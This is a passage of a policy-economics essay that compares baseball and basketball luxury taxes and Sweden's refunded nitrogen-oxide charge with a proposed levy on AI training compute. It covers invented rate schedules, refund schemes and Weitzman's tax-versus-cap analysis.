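Half of baseball's 30 teams have paid the luxury tax at least once since 2003, for a combined $1.63 billion. But in 2018 only two teams went over the threshold, and Baseball Prospectus argues that the tax was working as an informal salary cap. The New York Yankees said publicly that they wanted to stay under the threshold, and the Dodgers prepared a five-year plan for investors on how the team would avoid the tax. Once the richest teams treated the threshold as a limit, their competitors had less reason to spend heavily.

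That restraint did not last. Eight teams paid the tax in 2023, and nine paid in each of the next two years. Teams owed a total of $714 million for 2024 and 2025, or 44 percent of everything the league had collected since 2003. In his first five seasons as owner, Cohen spent $1.11 billion on the Mets' payroll and $320 million on tax without winning a title. The Dodgers' estimated payroll for 2026 is $433.1 million, higher than in 2025, and *The 2026 Dodgers and Top 10 Most Expensive MLB Payrolls* (Miller, 2026) projects that their tax will exceed $180 million.

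Part of the increase comes from the threshold rising more slowly than salaries. Total league payroll grew by 31 percent between 2021 and 2025, while the threshold rose by only 15 percent, from $210 million to $241 million. A team could therefore cross the threshold just by raising its payroll at the same rate as the rest of the league.

Other teams still plan around the tax. The Chicago Cubs began the 2026 season only $25,000 under the threshold. Atlanta paid the tax two years in a row, then dropped below the threshold in 2025. But the tax has little direct effect on the many teams that spend far less. By Baseball Prospectus's count, about 16 teams were at least $50 million below the threshold in 2024. The tax seems to discourage spending by teams near the threshold, while the very richest teams can still exceed it and pay.

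Basketball's tax appears to restrain its biggest spenders much more. In 2023–24, eight teams owed a total of $525 million in tax, including $176.9 million from the Warriors, according to Front Office Sports. In early 2026, Hoops Rumors counted 14 teams on course to pay the tax for the 2025–26 season. Seven of them traded away enough salary before the league's trade deadline to finish below the tax threshold. Cleveland cut its bill from a projected $164 million to $68.7 million by trading players, according to Front Office Sports (2026).

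The highest NBA payroll in 2025–26 was 13 percent above the tax line, while the Dodgers' 2025 payroll was 73 percent above baseball's threshold. Basketball's much higher tax rates could explain the difference, but so could its limits on individual salaries and on the ways a team can add players. The aprons clearly matter, too. According to Basketball Reference, the New York Knicks were less than $400,000 below the second apron and the Los Angeles Lakers were about $600,000 below the first. Teams would have little reason to stop so close to those lines if the tax were the only thing limiting their spending.

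Basketball's tax depends on a team's payroll at the end of the regular season, so a team can employ an expensive player for most of the season and trade him away before the tax is calculated. The drop from 14 teams paying the tax to seven therefore exaggerates how much the tax reduced spending over the whole season.

### Whether they even out competition

A tax on the richest teams can make competition more equal only if payroll has a strong effect on winning. In baseball the link is fairly weak. The Sling's *Major League Baseball Owners Are Agitating (Again) for a Salary Cap* compares each team's winning percentage with its payroll relative to the league average. Relative payroll accounted for 18.1 percent of the variation in winning from 1988 to 2006, and 13 percent from 2011 to 2024. Luck, injuries and good young players on low salaries help explain the rest.

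The lower figure for the later period is consistent with the tax having made money less decisive. But the earlier period also includes several seasons with a tax, and revenue sharing and the supply of players changed as well, so The Sling's comparison, which was not meant to test the tax, cannot isolate its effect. Noah Davis and Michael Lopez, writing for the statistics site FiveThirtyEight, argued instead that money buys more wins than it used to.

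A study of all 30 teams from 2002 to 2010, published in the *Academy of Business Research Journal* in 2013, found that larger payrolls correlated with more wins but not with higher average profits. The correlation doesn't establish that spending caused the wins, since a winning team may also raise its payroll because it expects to keep winning. If the pattern reflects owners' choices, it suggests that some value winning for its own sake and that a tax that only makes extra spending unprofitable would not stop them.

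Recent results are mixed evidence on whether baseball has become more equal. The Dodgers won the World Series, the championship final, in 2024 and 2025, but the Milwaukee Brewers beat them four games to none in the round before the 2026 final. CityNews' *MLB says it is locking out players, advancing labor fight* (2026) reports that Milwaukee then won the first World Series since 1991 between two teams with payrolls in the bottom half of the league. Gonzalez and Schoenfield's *How Los Angeles Dodgers, Tampa Bay Rays spend to win* (2026) puts the whole roster of the losing finalists, the Tampa Bay Rays, at about $90 million. The Dodgers' tax bill for the previous year was almost twice that. However, a few short series between good teams are weak evidence either way.

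The most common measure of unequal spending is also misleading, because it counts tax payments as spending. By this measure, the Associated Press reports that the five highest-spending baseball teams spent 3.6 times as much as the five lowest in 2021, and a record 4.7 times as much in 2025. The players' union objects to including the tax. The reported payrolls and tax bills imply that the 2025 ratio would have been only about 3.7 without it, so most of the apparent increase since 2021 probably comes from the tax.

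Distributing the revenue from a luxury tax could have a stronger effect than the tax itself. In a 2009 theoretical model by Helmut Dietl, Markus Lang and Stephan Werner, economists at the University of Zurich, teams above a payroll line pay the tax and teams below it receive the money. Small-market teams can then pay higher salaries, while large-market teams change their behaviour little. The league becomes more balanced, but total spending on players rises.

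Teams do not always spend the payments they receive. Baseball Prospectus found nine teams at least $100 million below the tax threshold in 2024, the same number as about six years earlier, even though some of the tax money now goes to such teams. The Rays, the Detroit Tigers and the Athletics each spent only about a third of their revenue on players. A payment that does not depend on how much a team spends gives it no direct reason to spend more.

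European football has also considered a luxury tax. The Independent's *Why a Premier League luxury tax would lead to financial chaos* reports that UEFA, the sport's European governing body, resisted the idea because the wealthiest clubs could keep paying the tax. The article also argues that the American experience does not apply to Europe, because American leagues redistribute talent between teams. In a draft, for example, weak teams usually choose first from the best young players.

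### Baseball's dispute over a salary cap

Baseball's labour contract expired at 11:59 p.m. on 1 December 2026. The owners locked the players out two minutes later, stopping signings and trades, according to WPXI's *MLB owners lock out players after CBA expires; 2027 season at risk* (2026). The contract's expiry leaves the 2027 tax rates unsettled, with opening day due on 24 March. The owners want to replace the present system with a hard cap and a minimum payroll.

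The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in May the owners proposed a cap of $245.3 million and a minimum of $171.2 million for 2027. The cap is barely above the 2026 tax threshold, so teams could spend little more than they can now spend without being taxed. A team with the Dodgers' estimated 2026 payroll would have to cut it by 43 percent, while the Rays would have to spend a good deal more. Because the minimum would raise some payrolls, the proposal's effect on total payroll is less clear than the cap alone suggests. A minimum would serve no purpose in a levy on AI training.

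Rob Manfred, baseball's commissioner, says small-market teams operate at a profound disadvantage. The players' union says the owners want higher profits and more valuable teams. Scott Boras, a players' agent, says private equity investors in the teams want fixed costs. Since a salary cap would save owners money even if it did nothing for competition, their demand for one is weak evidence that the luxury tax has failed.

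Baseball shows how hard it is for a league to switch from a tax to a cap. Players accepted the tax in the 1990s, after the owners' previous attempt to impose a cap had led to a strike and the cancellation of the 1994 World Series. By 1 December 2026 the league and the players' union had met 25 times without agreement, and the league had already sued the union to head off possible antitrust claims.

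### How far the comparison reaches AI

A sports league controls who may compete. A new baseball team cannot join MLB without the league's approval, and an existing team cannot escape the tax by playing in another country. The league also sees every contract and salary. An AI developer, by contrast, can start up without its competitors' permission, move some of its training abroad and keep its computing records private.

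Players' unions also bargain with leagues over the rules that limit pay, so American antitrust law largely exempts those rules. AI companies have no comparable bargaining partner. A government would have to impose a levy by law, and the developers paying it would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

Sports teams need opponents who can give them a good game, so a team owner has some interest in keeping weaker rivals competitive. Anthropic, by contrast, could sell access to Claude even if OpenAI did not exist. In the earlier contest example, developers could gain from restraining one another, but that gain comes from lower costs, and each would still prefer its rivals to fail.

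When a luxury tax leads a baseball team to spend less, most of what it saves would otherwise have gone to players. The league still has roughly the same players and plays the same number of games. Spending on AI training, by contrast, uses chips, electricity and researchers' time, and may produce discoveries that others can use. A levy that reduces this spending frees those resources for other uses but may also prevent some discoveries.

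Luxury taxes and training levies differ most in whom the spending harms. If the Dodgers outbid everyone for a pitcher, the harm falls almost entirely on rival teams and their fans. A league can therefore judge its tax by whether spending becomes more equal. A training levy is supposed to protect people outside the industry from a dangerous model, and making developers more equal could defeat that purpose. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a smaller gap between competitors often led them to take less care over safety. The Zurich model's result is also a problem for a training levy, because paying the proceeds to weaker developers might increase total training.

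Sports evidence is more useful on the narrower question of how rivals respond to a price. Baseball's top rate of 110 percent did not stop the Dodgers or the Mets from spending above the tax threshold. If each dollar of computing Anthropic uses for research already costs it $3 in lost sales, as the previous section assumed, a 110 percent levy would reduce its training by only about a quarter in the simple contest. Baseball makes that result easier to believe, though it does not prove that AI developers would behave this way. Basketball's experience suggests that much higher rates, combined with restrictions that teams cannot pay to avoid, hold rich competitors closer to a limit.

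Higher rates for repeat payers are riskier in AI than in sport. Under baseball's rule, a developer could keep its research compute below the threshold for one year, then do its largest training runs the next year at the lowest rates. Basketball's rule is harder to exploit, because a team that is over the threshold every year has to stay under it for two of four seasons to escape the repeater rates. Even under that rule, a developer could save chips and ideas for a year of heavy spending, which a basketball team cannot do with games.

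Basketball's trading deadline also shows why the date of measurement matters. If a levy counted chips on the last day of the year, developers would have a reason to lend them out for a week. A levy on all the research compute used during the year would prevent this, since it would still cover training done before the chips were lent out.

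## Setting the threshold and rates, and sharing out the proceeds

Whoever drafts a training levy has to decide the threshold at which it starts, how steeply it rises and who receives the money. These decisions affect one another. A refund can offset much of the effect of a high rate, and payments to smaller developers can finance more training than the levy prevents.

### An invented schedule

The schedule used here is invented. It applies to a developer's yearly spending on research compute, with all chips valued at the market rent whether the developer owns or rents them:

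- no tax on the first $10 billion;
- 25 percent on the next $5 billion;
- 75 percent on the next $5 billion;
- 200 percent on everything above $20 billion.

A developer that spends $24 billion owes $1.25 billion at 25 percent, $3.75 billion at 75 percent and $8 billion at 200 percent, for a total of $13 billion. That is 54 percent of its spending, although its marginal rate is 200 percent.

| Spending in the year | Levy | Share of spending | Rate on the next dollar | Levy with repeat surcharge |
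|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | 0% | 25% | $0 |
| $12 billion | $0.5 billion | 4% | 25% | $1.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $1.25 billion | 8% | 75% | $3.75 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 25% | 200% | $10 billion |
| $24 billion | $13 billion | 54% | 200% | $20 billion |
| $30 billion | $25 billion | 83% | 200% | $35 billion |

The last column is for developers that also spent more than $10 billion the year before. They pay a surcharge of another 50 percentage points on all spending above $10 billion. At $24 billion, the excess is $14 billion, so the surcharge adds $7 billion.

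This surcharge creates a notch. If a developer plans to spend $24 billion next year, going one dollar over $10 billion this year adds $7 billion to next year's bill. The law could avoid this by applying the extra 50 points only to the smaller of the two years' excesses. That extra dollar would then add 50 cents to next year's bill.

The ordinary brackets create only kinks, points where the tax rate on the next dollar jumps but the total tax bill does not. Developers' spending would tend to cluster at these points. If a developer values another dollar of research at $1.50, it will spend past $10 billion, where that dollar costs $1.25 with tax, and stop at $15 billion, where it costs $1.75.

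Faivre and Cen list a cap on a company's total bill among the options for an AI tax. A cap would defeat the purpose of this tax, which is to limit spending on frontier training. If no developer could owe more than $13 billion, spending above $24 billion would be untaxed, and the biggest spender would face a marginal rate of zero.

Rising rates make sense only if a dollar of research does more harm at a developer that spends $24 billion than at one that spends $12 billion. This is plausible if the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead. If the danger depends on the industry's total spending, every dollar should be taxed at the same rate, and the only good reason to exempt the first $10 billion is to spare small firms the paperwork.

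The top rate is high because chips are scarce. If each dollar of research computing already costs Anthropic $3 in lost sales, as assumed earlier, a flat 25 percent levy would cut its research by only 8 percent in the simple contest. A 75 percent levy would cut it by 20 percent, and a 200 percent levy by 40 percent.

### Which developers would pay

Anthropic would have owed nothing in 2025, when all its compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion. At the pace Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of 2026, it would spend about $12 billion on research that year and owe roughly $500 million.

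OpenAI would owe far more: $15 billion, if half of the roughly $50 billion it committed to compute for 2026 goes to research. Both figures are rough, and Alphabet does not publish a comparable figure for Google.

On these numbers, OpenAI would pay nearly all of the tax. This is a drawback because a levy that only the leader pays encourages its rivals to spend more. Starting every bracket $5 billion lower would raise Anthropic's bill to about $2.75 billion and OpenAI's to $25 billion. Anthropic would then be in the 75 percent bracket and have a stronger reason to limit its spending.

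A well-placed threshold can also become outdated within a year. A developer that doubled its spending from $10 billion in a year would go from owing nothing to the edge of the top bracket.

### Adjusting for cheaper hardware

Suppose the rent for a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, another invented figure. A threshold fixed in dollars then goes out of date, as the table shows, and a percentage rate raises less money per unit of computing.

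| Years from now | Rent for what one chip-hour does today | Computing that $10 billion buys | Threshold that exempts today's amount | Top rate that keeps today's tax per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | 100 | $10 billion | 200% |
| 1 | $2.10 | 143 | $7 billion | 286% |
| 2 | $1.47 | 204 | $4.9 billion | 408% |
| 3 | $1.03 | 292 | $3.4 billion | 583% |

After about two and a half years, an untaxed $10 billion would buy as much computing as the heavily taxed $24 billion buys today. A government worried about what a given amount of computing can produce would therefore tie the threshold to an index of computing rents, so that it falls as rents fall. More small developers would then have to file returns. If the government only wants to slow whichever developer is ahead, it has less reason to lower the threshold.

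A charge in dollars per FLOP would avoid the rising percentages in the last column. In the example, the top rate starts as a $6 tax on $3 of computing. A fixed charge would stay at $6, but the price of that computing, including tax, would still fall from $9 to about $7 in three years. To keep it at $9, the government would have to raise the charge as hardware became cheaper.

The threshold could also be a share of what the leading developers spend. If it were half the average of the top three, and each of them spent another $2 billion, the untaxed amount would rise by $1 billion. The leaders could therefore avoid part of the levy by all raising their spending.

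### Yearly accounts or separate runs

A yearly levy gives developers a reason to shift spending from one year to the next. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on ordinary research and plans a twelve-month project that costs another $10 billion. If the project starts in January, the developer spends $20 billion that year and owes $5 billion. If it starts in July, the developer spends $15 billion in each of two years and owes $2.5 billion in total, even though the project still takes twelve months.

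The law could instead apply a twelfth of each bracket to each month's spending. The developer would then owe $5 billion whichever month the project started in, although a developer whose spending varied from month to month could owe more than one that spent the same total evenly. Averaging over several years would also make the starting date matter less, but it would reduce the levy on a developer that spent heavily in one year and little in the others. If developers respond by actually carrying out a project more slowly, the levy is working as intended.

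Taxing each run separately would require a lower threshold. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, a developer that spends $24 billion on research compute would spend about $2.4 billion on all its final runs, and no single run would come near a $10 billion threshold. A threshold of $1 billion per run would tax the largest runs but leave most research untaxed. The yearly account is the better basis for a levy, with a separate limit on single runs, as in Calero's plan.

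### Who may change the rates

Nobody can predict how strongly developers will respond, so the first rates will probably be wrong. Calero suggests adjusting restrictions through a central body, automatic triggers, or a preset schedule based on a forecast of AI progress. The schedule would tighten or ease the restrictions unless officials intervened. He expects central decisions to be slow compared with the pace of the technology.

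To watch for the danger that AI starts to speed up its own development, he would combine several warning signs, including how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of computing goes to internal research and how fast scores on capability tests are rising. Developers hold much of this evidence, and they would have a reason to understate it if it could trigger higher taxes on them.

A simpler trigger could be based on the returns that developers file for the levy. Every rate would rise by a quarter if the taxed developers' combined research compute grew by more than a set percentage in a year, and the rates would fall if it shrank. This rule would correct the rates if officials had underestimated the value of winning. Developers might rush to train before an increase they could foresee, so small, frequent changes would work better than large ones.

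A levy weakens over time if nobody adjusts it because, as Calero notes, developers will pay more for computing as better algorithms make it more productive. He sees some advantage in this weakening, which releases part of the overhang that a fixed cap would build up.

A rate can go unadjusted for many years, as Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides shows. Sweden has charged operators of large boilers for these emissions since 1992, at a rate parliament sets in law. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the rate stayed at 40 kronor a kilogram until 2008, when it rose to 50, and it was still 50 in 2024.

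Frequent changes give companies more chances to lobby, and Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates. An independent body is one protection against this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, describe the bipartisan commission in Sanders's bill, which is modeled on the Federal Reserve to shield it from political pressure. That commission would hold the public's shares in AI companies and would not set tax rates, but a similar body could choose rates within a range fixed by Congress, subject to the legal limits on delegating the power to tax.

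Calero is undecided about when to create this authority. A weak levy passed early would be easier to accept, and the government could raise it if the evidence justified it. But once officials have the power to slow AI down, they may use it where another policy would work better.

### Deductions and credits

The federal corporate tax rate in the United States is 21 percent. If the law let developers deduct the levy like other costs, a profitable developer that owed $13 billion would save $2.73 billion in corporate tax, so the levy's net cost would be $10.27 billion.

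Letting a developer deduct the levy from its taxable income lowers the effective rate on each additional dollar of training above $20 billion from 253 percent to 200 percent. That dollar costs $3 including the levy, and corporate tax takes 21 percent of what it earns. If the developer can deduct all $3 at once, it breaks even when the training earns $3, just as it would without corporate tax. If it can deduct the training dollar but not the levy, the training has to earn $3.53, the same as under a fully deductible levy of 253 percent.

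A loss-making developer has no corporate tax for the deduction to reduce. It can carry the deduction forward, but the deduction loses value the longer the developer waits to use it. OpenAI would therefore pay the whole levy in cash, while Google would recover about a fifth of it. Forbidding the deduction would treat them alike for now and make the levy stronger.

American law also gives a tax credit to companies that increase their research, and some rented computing qualifies. A credit of 10 cents per extra dollar spent would cancel 40 percent of the levy in the 25 percent bracket but only 5 percent in the top one. If the levy itself counted as a research expense, the credit would return another $1.3 billion of the $13 billion, so the law should exclude levy payments from the credit.

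Tax relief for equipment matters less. A company that buys $4 billion of chips saves $840 million in tax whether it deducts the cost immediately or over four years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, getting the whole saving in the first year is worth about $89 million more, or about 2 cents per dollar spent on chips. The relief goes to the owner of the chips, often a cloud company, and reaches the developer only if the owner lowers the rent.

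### Refunding every developer equally

Developers would oppose a levy less if they got the money back. Suppose four developers share the proceeds equally, and only one of them, which spends $24 billion, owes the levy. It pays $13 billion, and all four receive $3.25 billion each.

The refund also weakens the levy. When the payer spends another dollar, it owes $2 more, but 50 cents of that comes back as its quarter share. Its true marginal rate is 150 percent. With n developers and a stated rate of t, the true rate is:

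t × (1 − 1/n)

| Developers sharing equally | True rate when the law says 200% | Stated rate needed for a true 200% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 400% |
| 4 | 150% | 267% |
| 10 | 180% | 222% |
| 20 | 190% | 211% |

Equal shares also reward companies simply for being counted as developers. If the payer registered a subsidiary as a fifth developer, it would collect two shares of $2.6 billion instead of one of $3.25 billion, and its true marginal rate would fall to 120 percent. Counting related companies together would prevent this, but an independent firm could still rent a few chips, call itself a developer and collect $2.6 billion.

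### Sweden's refunded charge

Sweden divides the proceeds of its charge on nitrogen oxides, pollutants formed when fuel burns, according to each plant's output rather than paying per company. Measuring the emissions requires continuous monitoring, which was too expensive for small plants, so the charge applied only to large ones. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) explains that an ordinary tax on large plants alone would have put them at a disadvantage to small ones. The refund reduced that disadvantage and softened the industry's resistance to a high rate.

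The charge began with about 200 plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. As monitoring became cheaper, Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 in 1996 and 25 in 1997. Each plant pays for every kilogram it emits, and the agency returns nearly all the money in proportion to the useful energy each plant produces. A plant's total cost is:

C = c(e, q) + te − t(q/Q)E

- e is the plant's emissions and q is its output of useful energy.
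- c(e, q) is the cost of producing that output with those emissions.
- t is the charge per kilogram.
- E and Q are the emissions and output of all the plants together.

If the plant cuts one kilogram, it saves t, but the pool also shrinks by t, and the plant loses its share of that, which is its share of total output, q/Q. Its net gain is t(1 − q/Q). According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, no owner has ever produced more than 12 percent of the total in a year, so a charge of 50 kronor has always worked like a tax of at least 44 kronor.

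In 2024 the plants emitted 11,453 tonnes and owed 573 million kronor. Naturvårdsverket kept 11 million for administration, set aside a reserve for appeals, and returned 8.61 kronor for each megawatt-hour. The table shows the result for three imaginary plants that each produced 100,000 megawatt-hours.

| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Charge | Refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 kg | 500,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | receives 361,000 |
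| 0.176 kg (the average) | 880,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | pays 19,000 |
| 0.300 kg | 1,500,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | pays 639,000 |

Of the 415 boilers and other production units covered by Sweden's refunded emissions charge, 113 received more in refunds than they paid, and the other 302 were net payers. Pulp and paper mills lost 43 million kronor overall, while power and heating plants gained 35 million. Because some plants gain, the charge has supporters within the industry. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, doubt that a plain tax of this size would have been politically possible. France's tax at the time was less than 1 percent of the Swedish level.

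#### What the charge achieved

Emissions per unit of energy fell by half between 1992 and 2007, and by 2024 they were about 57 percent below their 1992 level. The 2024 average was slightly higher than the 2014 average, and Naturvårdsverket describes progress as stagnant.

Sweden had also set emission limits for individual plants since 1988, so the charge may not be the only reason emissions fell. The best evidence that it helped comes from the plants that joined in 1996 and 1997. Sterner and Höglund found that these plants emitted about as much per unit on entry as the original plants had in 1992, and that their emissions then began to fall immediately. Naturvårdsverket adds that industrial emissions from combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by only about 18 percent, though process emissions may be harder to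 reduce.

In a survey of 114 plants, about a third of the reductions cost little or nothing, because once operators could see the measurements, they only had to adjust the combustion. If AI developers have similar waste in their research, detailed logs might reveal it. Developers would probably spend the savings on more experiments unless the tax made those too expensive.

Total emissions hardly changed at first, staying near 15,000 tonnes a year from 1992 to 2007 as the scheme took in more plants and energy output rose by 77 percent. This fits the design, which rewards plants for polluting less per unit of output, not for producing less. *Refunding Emission Payments* (Hagem, Hoel and Sterner, 2020) finds that a refund tied to output must be paired with a higher charge than a plain tax to achieve the same reduction, and that firms then put too much effort into cleaner technology and too little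 into cutting production.

That was a small drawback in Sweden, where Sterner and Höglund calculate that even an unrefunded charge would have reduced energy output by only 2 or 3 percent. It would be a serious drawback for a training levy, because the aim is to reduce the total amount of frontier research. If developers halved their research compute per dollar of sales while their sales doubled, they would do as much research as before.

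#### Applying the refund rule to AI

The closest AI equivalent of useful energy is service to customers. Developers could pay a levy on their research compute and get the money back in proportion to their customer revenue. This would give them a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, and registering another subsidiary would not increase their refund.

But the market has too few developers for the Swedish rule to work well. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two in the scheme, Anthropic would receive 63 percent of the refunds based on third-quarter revenue, and a stated rate of 200 percent would work like a rate of 74 percent for it. Adding Google and others would reduce the largest share, but no plausible list of frontier developers would bring it down to 12 percent. Developers with popular products would also receive larger refunds, which would help them pay for their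 next round of training.

Some of Sweden's administrative rules would transfer more easily. If a plant with approved equipment fails to measure its emissions for a limited time, *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (Swedish Code of Statutes, 1990) may require it to count one and a half times its usual emissions for those hours. A similar rule for computing logs would make gaps expensive. The Swedish EPA also audits sites every year and can correct a charge up to six years later, according to its guidance for plants, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*.

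The Swedish payment dates would be too late for AI. Plants pay by 1 October of the following year, 21 months after the first emissions that the bill covers. A developer could train and release several models in that time, or go bankrupt. Quarterly payments based on estimates would be safer.

### Paying only developers below the threshold

Paying the proceeds only to developers that owe no levy creates a large notch. If one developer pays $13 billion in levy and three keep their spending at or below the $10 billion threshold, each of the three receives $4.33 billion. A recipient that spends one dollar over the threshold owes 25 cents and loses the $4.33 billion.

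If every extra dollar of research earned the same amount, a recipient spending $10 billion would need to earn at least $1.93 on each one to make crossing the threshold worthwhile, compared with $1.25 without the payment. Once it had given up the $4.33 billion payment, it would have no reason to stop just past the threshold. The notch would therefore hold developers at $10 billion for a while, and they would then jump straight to $20 billion, where the top rate begins.

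The payments would also finance research below the threshold. Suppose the leader's three rivals were each spending $6 billion because they could not raise more, and the leader responded to the levy by cutting its spending from $30 billion to $24 billion. With $4.33 billion each from the levy, the three could raise their spending to $10 billion apiece without owing any tax. Total spending would rise from $48 billion to $54 billion, and the leader would face stronger rivals. The payments might make the competition both more equal and more expensive, as payments to weaker sports teams can.

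Forbidding recipients to spend the money on training would not help much, because they could spend it on serving customers and put the income from those customers into research.

Rules about who qualifies for a share also create problems. If any registered developer could claim one, a fourth firm that did almost no research would collect $3.25 billion. If developers had to spend at least $1 billion on research to qualify, that firm would have reason to spend $1 billion to receive $3.25 billion. Dividing the money in proportion to research spending would be worse. With three developers spending $6 billion each, any one of them would get back about 48 cents from the pool for the next dollar it spent.

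Sweden has seen only mild versions of this. It keeps nuclear plants out of the scheme because they would collect refunds with no emissions to reduce. When the threshold dropped in 1996, fifteen of the newly covered plants, with less than 2 percent of the scheme's output, were producing 50 to 55 gigawatt-hours. Sterner and Höglund suspect that some had earlier stayed just under 50 to avoid the charge. A refund worth billions of dollars to each of a few companies would be far more tempting.

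### Paying people outside the industry

If the money leaves the industry, the levy keeps its full strength, because another dollar of training above $20 billion still costs $3. The simplest option is to give it to the public. Divided equally, $13 billion would give each American about $38, which is too little to replace anyone's wages but might make the levy more popular.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would instead give the public shares in the developers. They estimate that the 50 percent stake proposed in Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, and argue that its board seats would let the public block harmful decisions. But a fund that owns half of the leading developers gains when they grow, and people who receive distributions from it may come to prefer faster development. Paying out the proceeds of a yearly levy in cash creates a weaker form of the same conflict of interest.

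The regulator needs money but could not use $13 billion. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, could receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. Sweden spends about 2 percent of the revenue from its charge on administration. The same share of $13 billion would be about $250 million, enough to fund an agency many times larger than the center.

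That agency would need a fixed budget rather than a percentage of the proceeds. If the $24 billion developer cut its spending to $20 billion, the proceeds would fall from $13 billion to $5 billion, because most of the revenue comes from the top bracket, but inspectors would still have as much to check. Congress could pay the regulator first from each year's levy and hold back a reserve for years in which developers train less.

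Safety research could absorb more money, but only gradually, because much of it requires trained people and access to the developers' own models, and both take time to arrange. Paying independent researchers would leave the levy's marginal rate unchanged, but paying the developers for their own safety work would return part of the money to them.

Norway has tried something similar with nitrogen oxides. Firms that join an agreement with the state are exempt from its tax on these emissions, and a fund helps to pay for equipment to cut them. The Norwegian government expects the tax to raise about 46 million kroner in 2026 and values the exemption at 1.7 billion kroner in 2025, so the state forgoes most of the potential revenue. Hagem and colleagues find that refunds of this kind can achieve a given reduction with a lower rate than a tax without refunds. Spending on AI safety would be harder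 to verify than a filter on a chimney, because a developer could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

Countries without frontier developers have a claim to some of the proceeds because a catastrophe would reach them too. But $13 billion spread over the whole world is less than $2 a person, which would be poor compensation. The money could achieve more as a conditional payment. For example, 100 countries could each receive $130 million a year for as long as they hosted no untaxed frontier training. This would create another notch, because a country would lose the whole payment once it hosted any such training, but here the sudden loss would be useful because it would discourage governments from admitting developers that wanted to avoid the levy. A developer with billions of dollars of tax at stake could still offer a government more than $130 million.

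## Choosing between a tax and a hard cap on economic grounds

Officials can get a hard cap wrong as easily as a tax rate, but the consequences differ. If they misjudge what computing is worth to developers, a tax leads to more or less training than they intended, while a cap holds training to the intended amount but may cost developers far more than expected. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two mistakes in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) and found that the choice depends largely on how quickly the harm rises as the activity grows.

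### Weitzman's formula

Suppose developers use x units of computing for research. Another unit is worth a + u − bx to them, net of its price, and does c + hx of harm to other people, both in millions of dollars.

- a is the value that officials expect the first unit to have.
- u is the officials' error about that value. It averages zero. Developers know u when they choose x, but officials have to fix the tax or the cap without knowing it.
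- σ² is the variance of u, the average of its square, so σ is roughly the size of a typical error.
- b is the slope of marginal private value: how much less each further unit is worth to developers.
- c is the harm done by the first unit.
- h is the slope of marginal harm: how much more harm each further unit does.

Officials set either instrument at the level that would be best if u were zero. The cap then keeps x the same whatever u turns out to be. Under the tax, developers use u/b more units than officials expected. The error makes those units worth u²/b more in total. But each successive unit is worth less and does more harm, which takes away (b + h)u²/(2b²). Subtracting the second amount from the first and averaging gives the tax's expected advantage over the cap:

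σ²(b − h)/(2b²)

The tax is better if b is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. In an invented example, a is 100, b is 2, and u is equally likely to be 10 or −10, so σ is 10. Harm rises slowly in one case (c = 70, h = 1) and quickly in the other (c = 20, h = 6). Officials who expect u to be zero want 10 units of computing in both cases. They can cap computing at that amount or tax it at $80 million per unit.

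| | Harm rises slowly, h = 1 | Harm rises quickly, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, if u is 10 or −10 | 13.3 or 6.7 units | 11.25 or 8.75 units |
| Amount under the tax | 15 or 5 units | 15 or 5 units |
| Amount under the cap | 10 units | 10 units |
| Average loss from the tax | $4.2 million | $56.25 million |
| Average loss from the cap | $16.7 million | $6.25 million |
| Tax's advantage | $12.5 million | −$50 million |

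When computing is worth more than expected, developers should use somewhat more of it, and the tax allows this. But if harm rises quickly as they use more, the tax lets them use much too much, because they should increase their use only a little.

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm. If officials misjudge c, a tax and a cap are wrong by the same amount, as long as the error is unrelated to u. The choice between them depends on how steeply the harm rises, while most arguments about AI risk concern how large it is.

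### Harm that jumps

Calero uses this reasoning to recommend caps on AI where harm arrives suddenly and taxes where it grows smoothly. A sudden jump in harm is the extreme case of a steep slope. Suppose a disaster costing $1.6 billion happens once computing passes a certain level, and officials know only that it lies between 11 and 15 units. A cap of 10 units prevents the disaster. The tax leads to 15 units half the time, so its expected damage is $800 million, far more than its flexibility could be worth.

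This argument depends on having some idea of where the danger begins. If it is equally likely to begin anywhere between 0 and 20 units of computing, a cap of 10 leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. Under the tax, the chance is 75 percent when developers use 15 units and 25 percent when they use 5, which also averages 50 percent. The expected damage is the same under both policies, but the tax is better by $25 million because developers use more computing when it is worth more.

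So a jump in danger at an unknown level favours a cap only if officials can name an amount that is probably safe and suspect that the danger begins not far above it. Models already in wide use are some evidence that the amounts spent training them are safe. This makes the case for a cap stronger near today's level than at ten times that level, where nobody can say whether the cap would be above or below the jump.

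### Where the model fits AI badly

In AI, whatever makes computing more valuable to developers may also make it more dangerous. A method that let AI agents do much better research would probably do both. If the harm of each unit rises or falls by $5 million when its value rises or falls by $10 million, the tax's advantage in the slow case changes from $12.5 million to −$12.5 million, because the tax permits the most training when training is riskiest. Calero, who argues for taxes, grants a similar exception because the companies willing to pay most may also bring the most risk, especially if the worry is software that improves itself.

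The formula also treats developers' gains as gains to society. In a race, part of what one developer gains comes from its rivals. If u reflects only a larger prize for the winner, the extra training it causes has no added social value, and in the slow case the cap beats the tax by $37.5 million.

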